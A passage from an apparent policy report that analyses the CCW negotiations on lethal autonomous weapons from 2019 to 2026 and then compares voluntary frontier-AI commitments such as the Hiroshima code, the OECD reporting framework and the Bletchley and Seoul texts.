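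Austria's position on limiting effects had a firm legal basis, because under Additional Protocol I an attack is already indiscriminate if its effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. Israel's shorter version would have kept this point. Deleting the whole clause did not change the law, but it removed a sentence in which Israel, Turkey and the United States, which are not parties to the protocol, would have accepted the point specifically for autonomous weapons.

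The provision on prediction and explanation was newer, since the December draft had asked only that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. The next day, a delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions, including one of traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. Turkey objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability.

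Austria complained at a preparatory meeting the following week of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had brought "at last minute", according to the UN's automatic transcript. Human Rights Watch was also disappointed, but considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

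The ICRC has wanted two new prohibitions since 2021. The first would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ban that the GGE deleted came closest to this. The second would ban autonomous weapons that target people, which even the December draft did not prohibit. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from the final session, supported a ban on targeting people but accepted that it could wait for treaty negotiations. On 3 December, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) urged states to return to the idea.

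Shortly before the adoption, Turkey said that the paragraphs still containing "must" were "intended to reflect existing obligations", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. It said they would apply to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. Turkey named six such paragraphs, including the one on legal reviews, and refused to accept them as evidence of customary law. It also said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard.

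One state's statement weakens any later argument that all the CCW parties accepted these paragraphs as general law, though it does not settle what the text means for other states. The opening words of principle (e) had given Turkey the same protection on legal reviews in 2019.

### Principle by principle

The table compares each principle with the December 2025 draft and then with the adopted elements, as In den Bosch, Turkey and the Korean comparison describe them.

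| Principle | December 2025 draft | By September 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) IHL applies | IHL "applies fully" to development and use | The elements affirm it | Kept |
| (b) Human responsibility | Names states, parties to conflict and individuals; repeats the life-cycle sentence | Part of the section on responsibility and accountability | Kept |
| (c) Human-machine interaction | Human judgement and control, with five measures | Control and human judgement, with weaker measures | Made more precise |
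| (d) Accountability | Same words on the chain of command; only use mentioned | Part of the same section as (b) | Kept |
| (e) Legal review | "Should" instead of "must"; adds reviews of modifications | "Must" returns; reviews of modifications deleted | Kept |
| (f) Security and proliferation | Only a restraint on acquiring or transferring unlawful weapons | Restraint deleted | Dropped |
| (g) Risk assessment | Testing, training, measures against bias | Risk measures over the life cycle | Made more precise |
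| (h) Help with compliance | No counterpart | No evident counterpart | Dropped |
| (i) No anthropomorphism | A related point: IHL binds people, not machines | No evident return of the drafting advice | Dropped |
| (j) Peaceful uses | No counterpart | No evident counterpart | Dropped |
| (k) The CCW as framework | A bracketed reference to the convention's scope | Characterisation applies within the CCW | Dropped as a principle |

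Principles (h), (j) and (k) had reassured particular governments, but they were of little use in a text about what states should do with weapons. Those governments still make the same points in speeches. In September 2026 Russia told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could bring large humanitarian advantages and that the CCW was the best place to discuss them. Turkey asked the GGE to record that nothing in the report limited legitimate research and industry.

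Losing principle (f) matters more. Neither the December draft nor the chair's outline of the adopted elements has a specific provision on hacking or theft. An enemy who feeds false signals to an autonomous weapon may be able to choose its targets. General duties to test a weapon and understand its effects cover some of this risk, but they don't cover someone stealing the weapon and selling it to an armed group.

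The largest addition is a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, which the 2019 principles deliberately avoided. Paragraph 25 of the final report characterises such a weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target and cause death, without intervention by a human operator. The December draft had described a "functionally integrated combination". In den Bosch thought the change avoided a term that delegations understood differently and didn't alter the meaning, but EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) doubts this.

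In the article, the international lawyer Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of a functionally integrated weapon. Under the new wording, sensors and software in a loose network might count as parts of the weapon simply because they can contribute to an attack, and some of them might then need a legal review. Sari notes that it is unclear whether the GGE intended this.

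### The wording on human control

In 2019 the United States had the stand-alone phrase "human control" removed from the GGE's report, which left "human-machine interaction" as the agreed term. Principle (d) kept "human command and control", but that phrase concerns how armed forces are organised and does not require a person to control a particular weapon.

The 2023 report brought back the word "control", calling control over these weapons necessary for upholding international law, but did not specify that people had to exercise it. A chair's summary described in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* would instead have had a human operator or commander exercise judgement over the operational context.

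By July 2024 the rolling text referred to "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) treated this as another way of saying meaningful human control. It also welcomed a sentence that covered weapons needing "only nominal human input after activation", because without it a state could have an operator press a button before every attack, with no time to look at the target, and claim that the weapon was not autonomous. The December 2025 draft does not include that sentence.

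A November 2024 version would have banned the use of these weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch. In the December 2025 draft, such control and judgement are "needed" to comply with international law, and states "should" ensure them through the five measures.

In September 2025 Pakistan gave "judgement" and "control" separate meanings. Judgement meant deciding whether a target is lawful, whether civilian harm would be excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control meant being able to act on those decisions, for example by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. The distinction is useful because an officer may recognise a mistake but be unable to recall the weapon.

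Before the final session, In den Bosch proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The UN's automatic transcript shows why the order mattered. Israel said that the original phrase, read as a single concept, suggested "ongoing human control over the operation of the system". Britain argued that control by people was only one part of a wider set of controls that help ensure compliance. Portugal insisted that control must be human by nature, and Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns.

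Ireland tried to connect the two ideas by proposing that people retain the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. The ICRC took a middle position. It thought IHL required people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

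Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new because the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. Canada would accept the new wording if the text kept people's role in deciding how much control an attack requires. The final report included the phrase "control and human judgment".

The United States, Britain and Israel thus avoided a phrase that might have implied continuous supervision. Supporters of human control still got more than they had in 2019, because the text now requires control instead of treating it as just one possible kind of human-machine interaction. The size of that gain depends on the accompanying measures, which Canada did not regard as existing or cumulative obligations.

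### One munition under both texts

Suppose an army buys the Marten, a fictional loitering munition that can fly for 90 minutes. A commander launches six of them into an area of 20 by 15 kilometres, with orders to destroy any mobile air-defence radar they find. Each Marten strikes once, so he has authorised up to six strikes without choosing the individual targets. The area contains three villages. Hills sometimes block the radio link, and the manufacturer updates the recognition software every month.

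Under the 2019 principles, the army must keep someone accountable for the attack and review the Marten's legality as far as its existing obligations require. It should assess the risks and consider whether an enemy could jam or steal the munition. The commander's choice of place, time and target type probably counts as human-machine interaction under principle (c). The principles would require the same things even if each Marten flew for nine hours and the salvo covered 3,000 square kilometres, and only IHL itself could rule out the attack.

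| Feature of the attack | 2019 principles | December 2025 draft | September 2026 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-minute flight | No specific limit | Limit the duration | Limit apparently kept |
| 300 square kilometres | No specific limit | Limit the area and define a perimeter | Limit on area apparently kept |
| Six strikes | No specific limit | Limit the number of engagements | No separate limit |
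| Lost radio link | A risk to consider | Timely deactivation and/or self-destruction | Deactivation apparently kept |
| Monthly software update | Review it if it makes the weapon "new" | Review it if it significantly affects targeting | No separate rule on updates |

Both later texts would make the commander consider the time and area, but neither sets a maximum, so he could record 90 minutes and 300 square kilometres as acceptable. As the ICRC told the GGE, the measures prescribe no size for the area and no maximum time. They do give lawyers and investigators something to ask about, which may still be very useful after a strike on the wrong vehicle.

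The deleted ban on unforeseeable effects would matter most late in the flight. After 80 minutes the commander's information about the area is old, and a radar vehicle may have parked beside a school. Under the December draft, he could not have used the Marten if he was unable to anticipate and limit its effects in those circumstances. Under the adopted text, only the ordinary rules on proportionality and precautions apply. A careful commander might make the same decision under either version, but the December draft would have made it harder for a commander to defend himself if he had been careless.

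His choice of target could even decide whether the Marten counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. Just before the adoption, In den Bosch recorded how the GGE understood "specific group of targets" in paragraph 25. According to the UN's automatic transcript, it means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. Giving the weapon a class of targets from which it makes its own selection does not exclude it from the characterisation.

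Paragraph 25 therefore covers the Marten when it is ordered to attack any radar in the area. It may not cover the Marten when the order is to destroy the four radars of a battery that scouts have already located, although the software still has to find and recognise them. IHL would apply in both cases, but the special measures might apply only in the first. A commander who wanted to avoid those measures could try to describe a broad search for targets as an attack on a known formation.

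The ICRC also proposed restricting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as the radars. A house or bridge becomes a military objective only because of its use, purpose or location, and that can change before a munition arrives. This restriction would have affected the Marten less than other weapons.

### Where the added detail came from

The principles probably influenced the structure of the later texts. The GGE's mandate required it to build on its earlier conclusions, and human responsibility, accountability and legal review all reappear in them. The clearest direct borrowings are the sentence on the life cycle and the phrase on the chain of command. Both were worded generally in 2019, so they cannot explain why the later drafts are more precise.

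The detailed provisions probably came from other sources. The limits on target type, duration and area follow the ICRC's recommendations, through the 2023 report. The December draft's passage on understandable interfaces, training and "unintended engagements" uses the vocabulary of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which the United States had been promoting in the GGE for years. The ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons restates IHL.

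The best argument for giving the principles more credit is that they gave states an occasion to compare their methods in the 2020 commentaries. Many of the commentaries mentioned limits on area and time, and similar limits appeared in later drafts. But the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC were promoting such limits anyway, and a chair could have asked about national practice without the principles.

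Much of the final wording must have come from new bargaining. The provision on prediction and explanation entered the text after December 2025 and was gone by September 2026. The phrases "control and human judgment" and "operating together" were added in the last weeks. Delegations bargained over this wording from the positions they held in 2026, and the 2019 text required none of it.

States were willing to replace even wording that all the CCW parties had endorsed in 2019. Principle (c) refers to compliance with "applicable international law, in particular IHL". In its statement to the final session, Human Rights Watch defended the same phrase in the draft by citing the guiding principles, which it misdated to 2024. Israel objected that the phrase might import obligations from other bodies of law. The United States and Britain preferred a narrower reference to the law "applicable in armed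 conflict", and In den Bosch later used that phrase to describe what the GGE had adopted.

In den Bosch was still considering in March 2026 whether to annex the elements to the report, as the GGE had done with the principles, according to the UN's automatic transcript. He put them in the report's conclusions instead. But the GGE reused one passage from 2019 word for word when it recommended that the November review conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Turkey called the qualifiers in that recommendation essential to its consent.

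## Did the principles bring a treaty closer or put it off?

The principles may have both helped and delayed a treaty, but neither effect was large. They gave the GGE agreed wording to build on, and in November 2026 the CCW parties decided to draft an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding. The principles also gave governments that oppose a treaty a text to cite. But Russia and the United States could have blocked a treaty in the CCW without that text, and their main argument against one is older than the principles.

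### A stepping stone or a substitute

Many supporters of a treaty think non-binding texts help bring one about, because states that first agree on what they can will have less to argue about when they negotiate law. Brazil made this argument for 42 states in September 2025, when it told the GGE that the rolling text was already a "sufficient basis for negotiations". A year later more than 70 states had said something similar, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Campaigners make the same argument. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes the result of a decade of talks as "a strong basis of common ground" for new law.

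Critics of the process think non-binding agreements can take the place of binding ones, because a government can endorse a text that requires nothing of it, take part in every meeting, and then argue that no more is needed. Shaffer and Pollack's idea that soft law can work against hard law fits this view. In Computer Weekly, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called the CCW process "a dead end" because the consensus rule lets a few countries block any meaningful measure. His colleague Max Tegmark complained in November 2026 that states had agreed it was enough "to just talk about the issue".

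Governments that oppose a treaty do not describe their position as delay. Russia holds that existing IHL already governs autonomous weapons. In a 2024 working paper cited by the legal news service Jurist, it argued that the GGE must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, and do so by consensus. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and in December 2021 it proposed a non-binding code of conduct that it said would promote responsible behaviour and compliance with the law. American delegates have also argued that the technology may spare civilians, and that a treaty written too early could therefore rule out useful weapons.

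The case against a treaty is coherent, since one that only restated IHL would add little, and Russia and the United States could refuse to join one that went further. Supporters of a treaty reply that IHL was not designed for automated targeting decisions, so armed forces need more specific rules. They also point to the mine ban treaty, which influenced some armed forces whose governments never joined. That example is less reassuring now that several European states have left the mine treaty over threats from Russia (Al-Monitor, 2026).

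Both readings can be partly true, since the same text may help a treaty's supporters in one year and its opponents in another. If the principles brought a treaty closer, later mandates should have become more demanding, and at least some reluctant states should have moved toward supporting a treaty. If the principles served as a substitute, opponents should have cited them as a reason to refuse anything further, and supporters should have lost interest in a treaty.

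### The failure of 2021

In November 2019 the CCW parties gave the GGE two years to produce recommendations on a "normative and operational framework" for the sixth review conference. The group's Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen, drafted substantive conclusions in 2021, but delegations could not agree on them at the last session in early December. The review conference opened a few days later with only a new mandate to adopt.

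That mandate gave the GGE ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Its text included the existing CCW protocols as an example, which pleased supporters of a treaty, and "other options", which left room for measures other than a treaty.

Switzerland (2021) expressed disappointment on behalf of sixteen states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany, Mexico and South Africa. It counted the endorsement of the eleven principles as progress on "framing issues", and said that progress on substance had been particularly significant in 2021 but that the GGE had failed to build on it. The sixteen states called the results insufficient for such an urgent subject and warned that technology might advance faster than the talks. They also asked states not to abuse consensus, and to invoke it to protect their positions only after exhausting "all other avenues".

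Governments that wanted the principles to lead to something more gave them only faint praise. This counts against the stronger forms of both readings, that the principles brought a treaty closer and that they put it off. After two years of work on the principles, opponents of a treaty were still unpersuaded, and its supporters said openly that they wanted more.

The mandates became more definite after 2019. The parties asked for "possible measures" in 2021, "a set of elements of an instrument" in 2023, and an instrument in 2026. Each step took two or three years and left the legal form open. Patient diplomats could see this as steady progress, but campaigners see the same decision postponed three times.

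### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no state has a veto. In 2023 Austria and other supporters of new rules took autonomous weapons to the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, where every UN member can vote. The committee's resolution was the first on the subject. Atlas of Wars published a statement by Italian campaigners who thought the resolution would open the way to negotiations.

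| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Work to complete the GGE's elements, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | An advance to "negotiations on an instrument" |

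The full Assembly votes again on each resolution the committee adopts. It passed the first three by 152 votes to 4, 166 to 3 and 164 to 6. None of these resolutions binds any state.

Support for the resolutions hardly changed over the four years, even as they went from asking for a report to asking for negotiations. The stepping-stone reading explains this pattern fairly well, though the steps were the resolutions and the rolling text more than the 2019 principles.

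The 2026 vote shows less support for a treaty than its size suggests. An "instrument" can be non-binding, so a state that wanted only guidelines could vote for the resolution. Discussing a similar resolution the year before, Stop Killer Robots (2025) had focused on the GGE's remaining sessions and the review conference, where states would have to make the decision.

The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against those of 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it was one of five opponents, with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The change of administration in Washington in January 2025 is a much better explanation for this shift than the principles, whose text stayed the same throughout.

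### Declarations outside the CCW

Governments also wrote non-binding texts on military AI elsewhere. The United States presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. The declaration covers all military uses of AI. Its measures include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

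Nearly sixty states had joined the US-led declaration on military AI by the end of 2024, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China, Russia, India and Brazil had not joined. The declaration partly overlaps with the 2019 principles but does not cite them. Most of its measures were already in the Pentagon's own rules. The declaration also states that it is without prejudice to discussions in other forums, so a government could sign it and still call for a treaty.

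Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined the declaration, and in October 2026 all three sponsored a proposal for a binding protocol. At least these three, then, did not treat the non-binding declaration as a substitute for a treaty. The declaration may still have helped the United States present itself as a leader on responsible military AI while it resisted new law in Geneva.

The Netherlands and South Korea initiated a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in February 2023. About sixty states, including the United States and China, supported the first summit's "call to action". The organisers had not invited Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, "Pathways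 to Action". The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Ukraine, but the United States and China declined.

The Hague and Seoul documents do not appear to cite the guiding principles either, and the A Coruña text continues the work of those two summits, not that of the GGE. All three contain similar ideas about human responsibility and testing, but by 2023 diplomats could have taken those ideas from NATO, the Pentagon or several national policies.

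Support fell at A Coruña, and the United States did not sign. If it simply preferred voluntary rules to binding ones, it should have been happy to, so its refusal is evidence against the view that military powers use voluntary texts as an easy way to avoid a treaty. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke there of a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves when their adversaries might not. That problem affects voluntary commitments too, once they seem likely to put a state at a disadvantage.

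SIPRI (2025) suggested that states might be missing an opportunity to align their discussions of autonomous weapons with broader ones on military AI. It thought states shared some common ground on autonomous weapons but needed more political will and leadership to produce anything from it. In July 2026, Just Security described the field as a "patchwork of existing initiatives", with great powers reluctant to write norms together.

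### The proposals before the 2026 conference

The GGE's mandate expired in 2026, so the seventh review conference, on 16–20 November, had to decide what came next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement that year. GGE chair In den Bosch had already said in March that states would realistically miss this deadline, because they found it hard to agree even on non-binding elements.

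In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted the most ambitious of the main proposals. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan for an expert group, open to all parties, that would negotiate in Geneva for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and give that year's annual meeting a draft protocol. The seven countries did not list any prohibitions, but they wanted the negotiators to build on the GGE's conclusions, particularly the 2026 elements.

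States that wanted binding law based their proposal on the 2026 elements, even though the text's legal status was undecided and the United States and Russia had helped to weaken it in September. Their choice is good evidence for part of the stepping-stone argument. But the more precise provisions in the elements came mostly from sources other than the 2019 principles.

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, circulated a compromise. It kept the aim of a draft protocol but allowed two years for it, with 15 days of negotiations each year.

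Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for international law on these weapons, and his accounts favour a treaty. He expected the United States and Russia to ask for voluntary measures, a veto and no firm deadline. He was mostly right, although the parties did set a date.

### A week in Geneva

The conference began with Russia objecting to the usual practice of letting observers, including the European Union, speak. Løvold (2026) had described the dispute the day before in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda, so delegates continued informally behind closed doors, without the observers.

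The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by NPR and Politico. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a protocol.

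Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. They were a large majority of the parties taking part, though some of those "open to" negotiating were lukewarm. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year, as the ICRC had asked.

The draft mandate then became weaker almost by the hour. Løvold reports these changes:

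| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
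| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate"; prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

Delegates also argued about what the instrument would do. By Thursday the draft said the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". This wording suited governments that had argued since before 2019 that IHL was sufficient, because a text can codify the law without changing it.

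Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that treaty supporters such as Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Officials announced the deal at 4:30 a.m.

The parties gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. They postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the GGE has finished drafting. Any party can therefore still refuse a protocol in 2028, even if it has accepted the whole draft.

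### What the parties did and did not agree to

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had chaired the conference, welcomed the mandate as "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might also be seen as falling short. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, also quotes Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, who saw two more years of "pushing the can down the road". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

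The Swiss assessment is a little generous, but it has some basis. In November 2019 Russia and the United States opposed even a political instrument. Seven years later both accepted a mandate to draft an instrument of some kind by a set date. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which was only to draft elements of one. But the two governments gave up very little, since they can stop the GGE at any point.

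It is less certain whether the conference endorsed the 2026 elements, as the GGE had recommended. Løvold, Jurist, ABC News and the Swiss ministry's announcement report only the new mandate. The omission is some evidence against an endorsement, which would have been worth mentioning, especially for a ministry defending the result. But review conferences adopt long final documents and reporters usually look for the mandate, so these accounts may have left an endorsement out.

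The elements are therefore firmly established as conclusions that the GGE adopted by consensus, but they do not yet have the status that the guiding principles gained when the parties themselves endorsed them. This could matter in 2027 if a delegation wants to reopen a paragraph and argues that only the experts' group accepted it.

### Would a treaty have been likelier without the principles?

If the CCW parties had failed to agree on any principles in November 2019, little would probably have changed inside the CCW. A protocol would still have needed Russia and the United States to accept it, or at least not object. Both had opposed one before the principles existed, and neither needed principle (a) to argue that IHL already applied.

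A treaty outside the CCW, like those on mines and cluster munitions, is a more serious possibility. After CCW parties agreed only on modest new limits on mines in May 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban, and they signed it in December 1997. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions after a CCW review conference in November 2006 failed to start negotiations on them. In each case, a visible failure in the CCW gave one government a reason to start negotiations elsewhere.

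The principles may have prevented a failure of this kind in 2019. They gave the parties an agreed result, and in principle (k) the parties endorsed the CCW as an appropriate place for the work. The foreign ministers of dozens of countries had also just attached the principles to their own declaration. A government considering a separate process would have had some trouble explaining why it was giving up on a forum it had recently praised.

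The GGE failed visibly two years after it adopted the principles, yet no government started treaty negotiations elsewhere. The sixteen states that complained in December 2021 promised to "spare no effort" in the same group. Russia invaded Ukraine two months later, and after that many European governments were less willing to accept limits that Russia would not share. Supporters of a treaty also wanted the main military powers to join it. These reasons are enough to explain why states stayed in the GGE, and the principles add little to the explanation.

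Even within the CCW, supporters had another option they did not use. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General must call a conference if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 and says all states could attend, including those outside the CCW. By August 2026, 66 parties had described the GGE's text as ready for negotiations.

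The 66 are a majority of one on paper, but probably not in practice, because some of them support negotiations only if everyone takes part. The conference would also have to settle how to adopt a text, a question that states have avoided since 1980. Still, because the option exists, the consensus rule is only part of the explanation. Many governments that want a treaty have so far preferred a weak process with Russia and the United States to a stronger one without them.

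The case that the principles brought a treaty closer is also limited, since almost all their wording was already in the GGE's 2018 report. Many more states called for new law after 2019, but the war in Ukraine, the spread of armed drones and steady campaigning are all more likely causes than the principles. Thirty states had called for a prohibition by November 2019, and campaigners counted 130 supporters of a binding instrument in 2026, though the two counts measure different things.

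Part of the answer may never be known, because the decisive bargaining in 2019 and 2026 took place in closed meetings. Outsiders do not know what instructions the Russian and American delegations had or what would have changed them. No government has said publicly that it considered leaving the CCW in 2019 and stayed because of the principles. An internal Austrian, Mexican or Brazilian government memo saying so would greatly strengthen the argument that the principles delayed a treaty.

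The GGE's report in 2028 will be another, imperfect test of whether the principles brought a treaty closer. If the parties adopt a protocol, supporters of the stepping-stone argument will be able to trace some of its wording back to 2019, but they will still have to explain why it took nine years. If the parties settle for voluntary guidelines, critics will say that this was always the plan. But both governments had a veto before anyone wrote the principles, and that veto would probably lead to the same result.

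## How do the voluntary commitments on frontier AI compare on paper?

The safety commitments that AI companies made at Seoul in May 2024 are the most demanding of the voluntary texts on frontier AI, because no other text combines a deadline with a promise to hold back a dangerous model. The Hiroshima code is closest in content to the 2019 guiding principles but, unlike them, has a public reporting system. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations mostly commit governments to working together. None of these texts is legally binding, and none deals with military use.

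### The Hiroshima principles and code

The G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. On 30 October that year, G7 leaders welcomed two texts and called on organisations developing advanced AI to commit to the second (G7, 2023).

The first, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, has eleven principles. They cover risk management before and after release, public reporting, incident sharing, internal governance, security, labels for AI-generated content, safety research, socially useful projects, technical standards, and data protection. The second, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, restates them as eleven "actions" under almost the same headings, with more detail.

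Action 1, on risk, is the longest. Under it, developers are to test their systems at several points, especially before release, with both internal and independent testers. They are also to give attention "as appropriate" to a list of risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city".

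More detail did not always make the code stricter. Under the principles, transparency about training data "should also be supported", but the code only lists transparency among measures a developer could take. The principles warn against systems that "enable criminal misuse", while the code uses "promote", which is easier to avoid because a company can enable fraud without promoting it.

The G7 presented both texts as interim guidance while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2024) reports that ministers endorsed a wider policy package on 1 December 2023. The package extended the eleven principles from developers to everyone who works with AI.

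### How the OECD reporting framework works

In the code, the G7 promised to propose monitoring tools. It gave this task to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. In the summer of 2024, the OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, and the OECD (2025) invited the first reports by 15 April. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

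The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections linked to the code's actions. Most of the questions are open-ended. For example, an organisation describes how it tests a system before moving it beyond development and how it protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also explains how it defines "unreasonable risks", so it can choose its own standard.

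The questionnaire leaves out some of the code's most specific content. It has no questions about biological or chemical weapons, or about the level of risk at which a developer would stop. A company could therefore answer every question without discussing the gravest risks on the code's list.

Organisations report at least once a year and attest that their answers are accurate. The OECD publishes the reports in full. Its staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess or verify the substance of the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The organisation's name and logo then appear on a public list. The OECD stresses that being listed does not mean it endorses an organisation's practices or certifies that the organisation complies with the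 code.

The OECD may remove an organisation that misses its yearly report, ignores a request for more information or behaves in a way that does not match its report. The last ground gives the system a little force, but the OECD does not check the answers, so it would probably have to rely on a journalist, a competitor or a former employee to notice a mismatch.

In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI in their work. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP. Wider participation may spread good habits, but most of the newcomers do not train frontier models and have little to report about the risks in action 1.

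### What governments declared at Bletchley and Seoul

Two days after the G7 statement, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration at a summit in Bletchley Park, England. China and the United States both took part, which makes the group politically broader than the G7. New Zealand joined a year later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

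The countries resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies and support an international research network. They accepted that their approaches might differ. The declaration gives developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encourages them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The only date it includes is 2024, when the countries planned to meet again.

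That meeting took place in Seoul, where the leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China, adopted another declaration on 21 May. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they supported the creation of AI safety institutes, cooperation between them, and work to put the Hiroshima code into practice.

The Seoul Declaration requires nothing of companies. Its signatories "note" the commitments that companies made at the same summit, which in diplomatic texts means acknowledging them without endorsing them.

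Ministers went somewhat further the next day. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI, including the risk that it helps people build biological and chemical weapons. The signatories of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) include India, Kenya and Mexico, but again not China.

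### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The companies include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined the following February. DeepSeek, another prominent Chinese developer, was in neither group.

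Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) specify what a company has to do:

- assess risks over a model's life cycle, including before release
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced
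- explain how it chose the thresholds, with specific examples
- describe how it will keep risks below them and what it will do if a model reaches one
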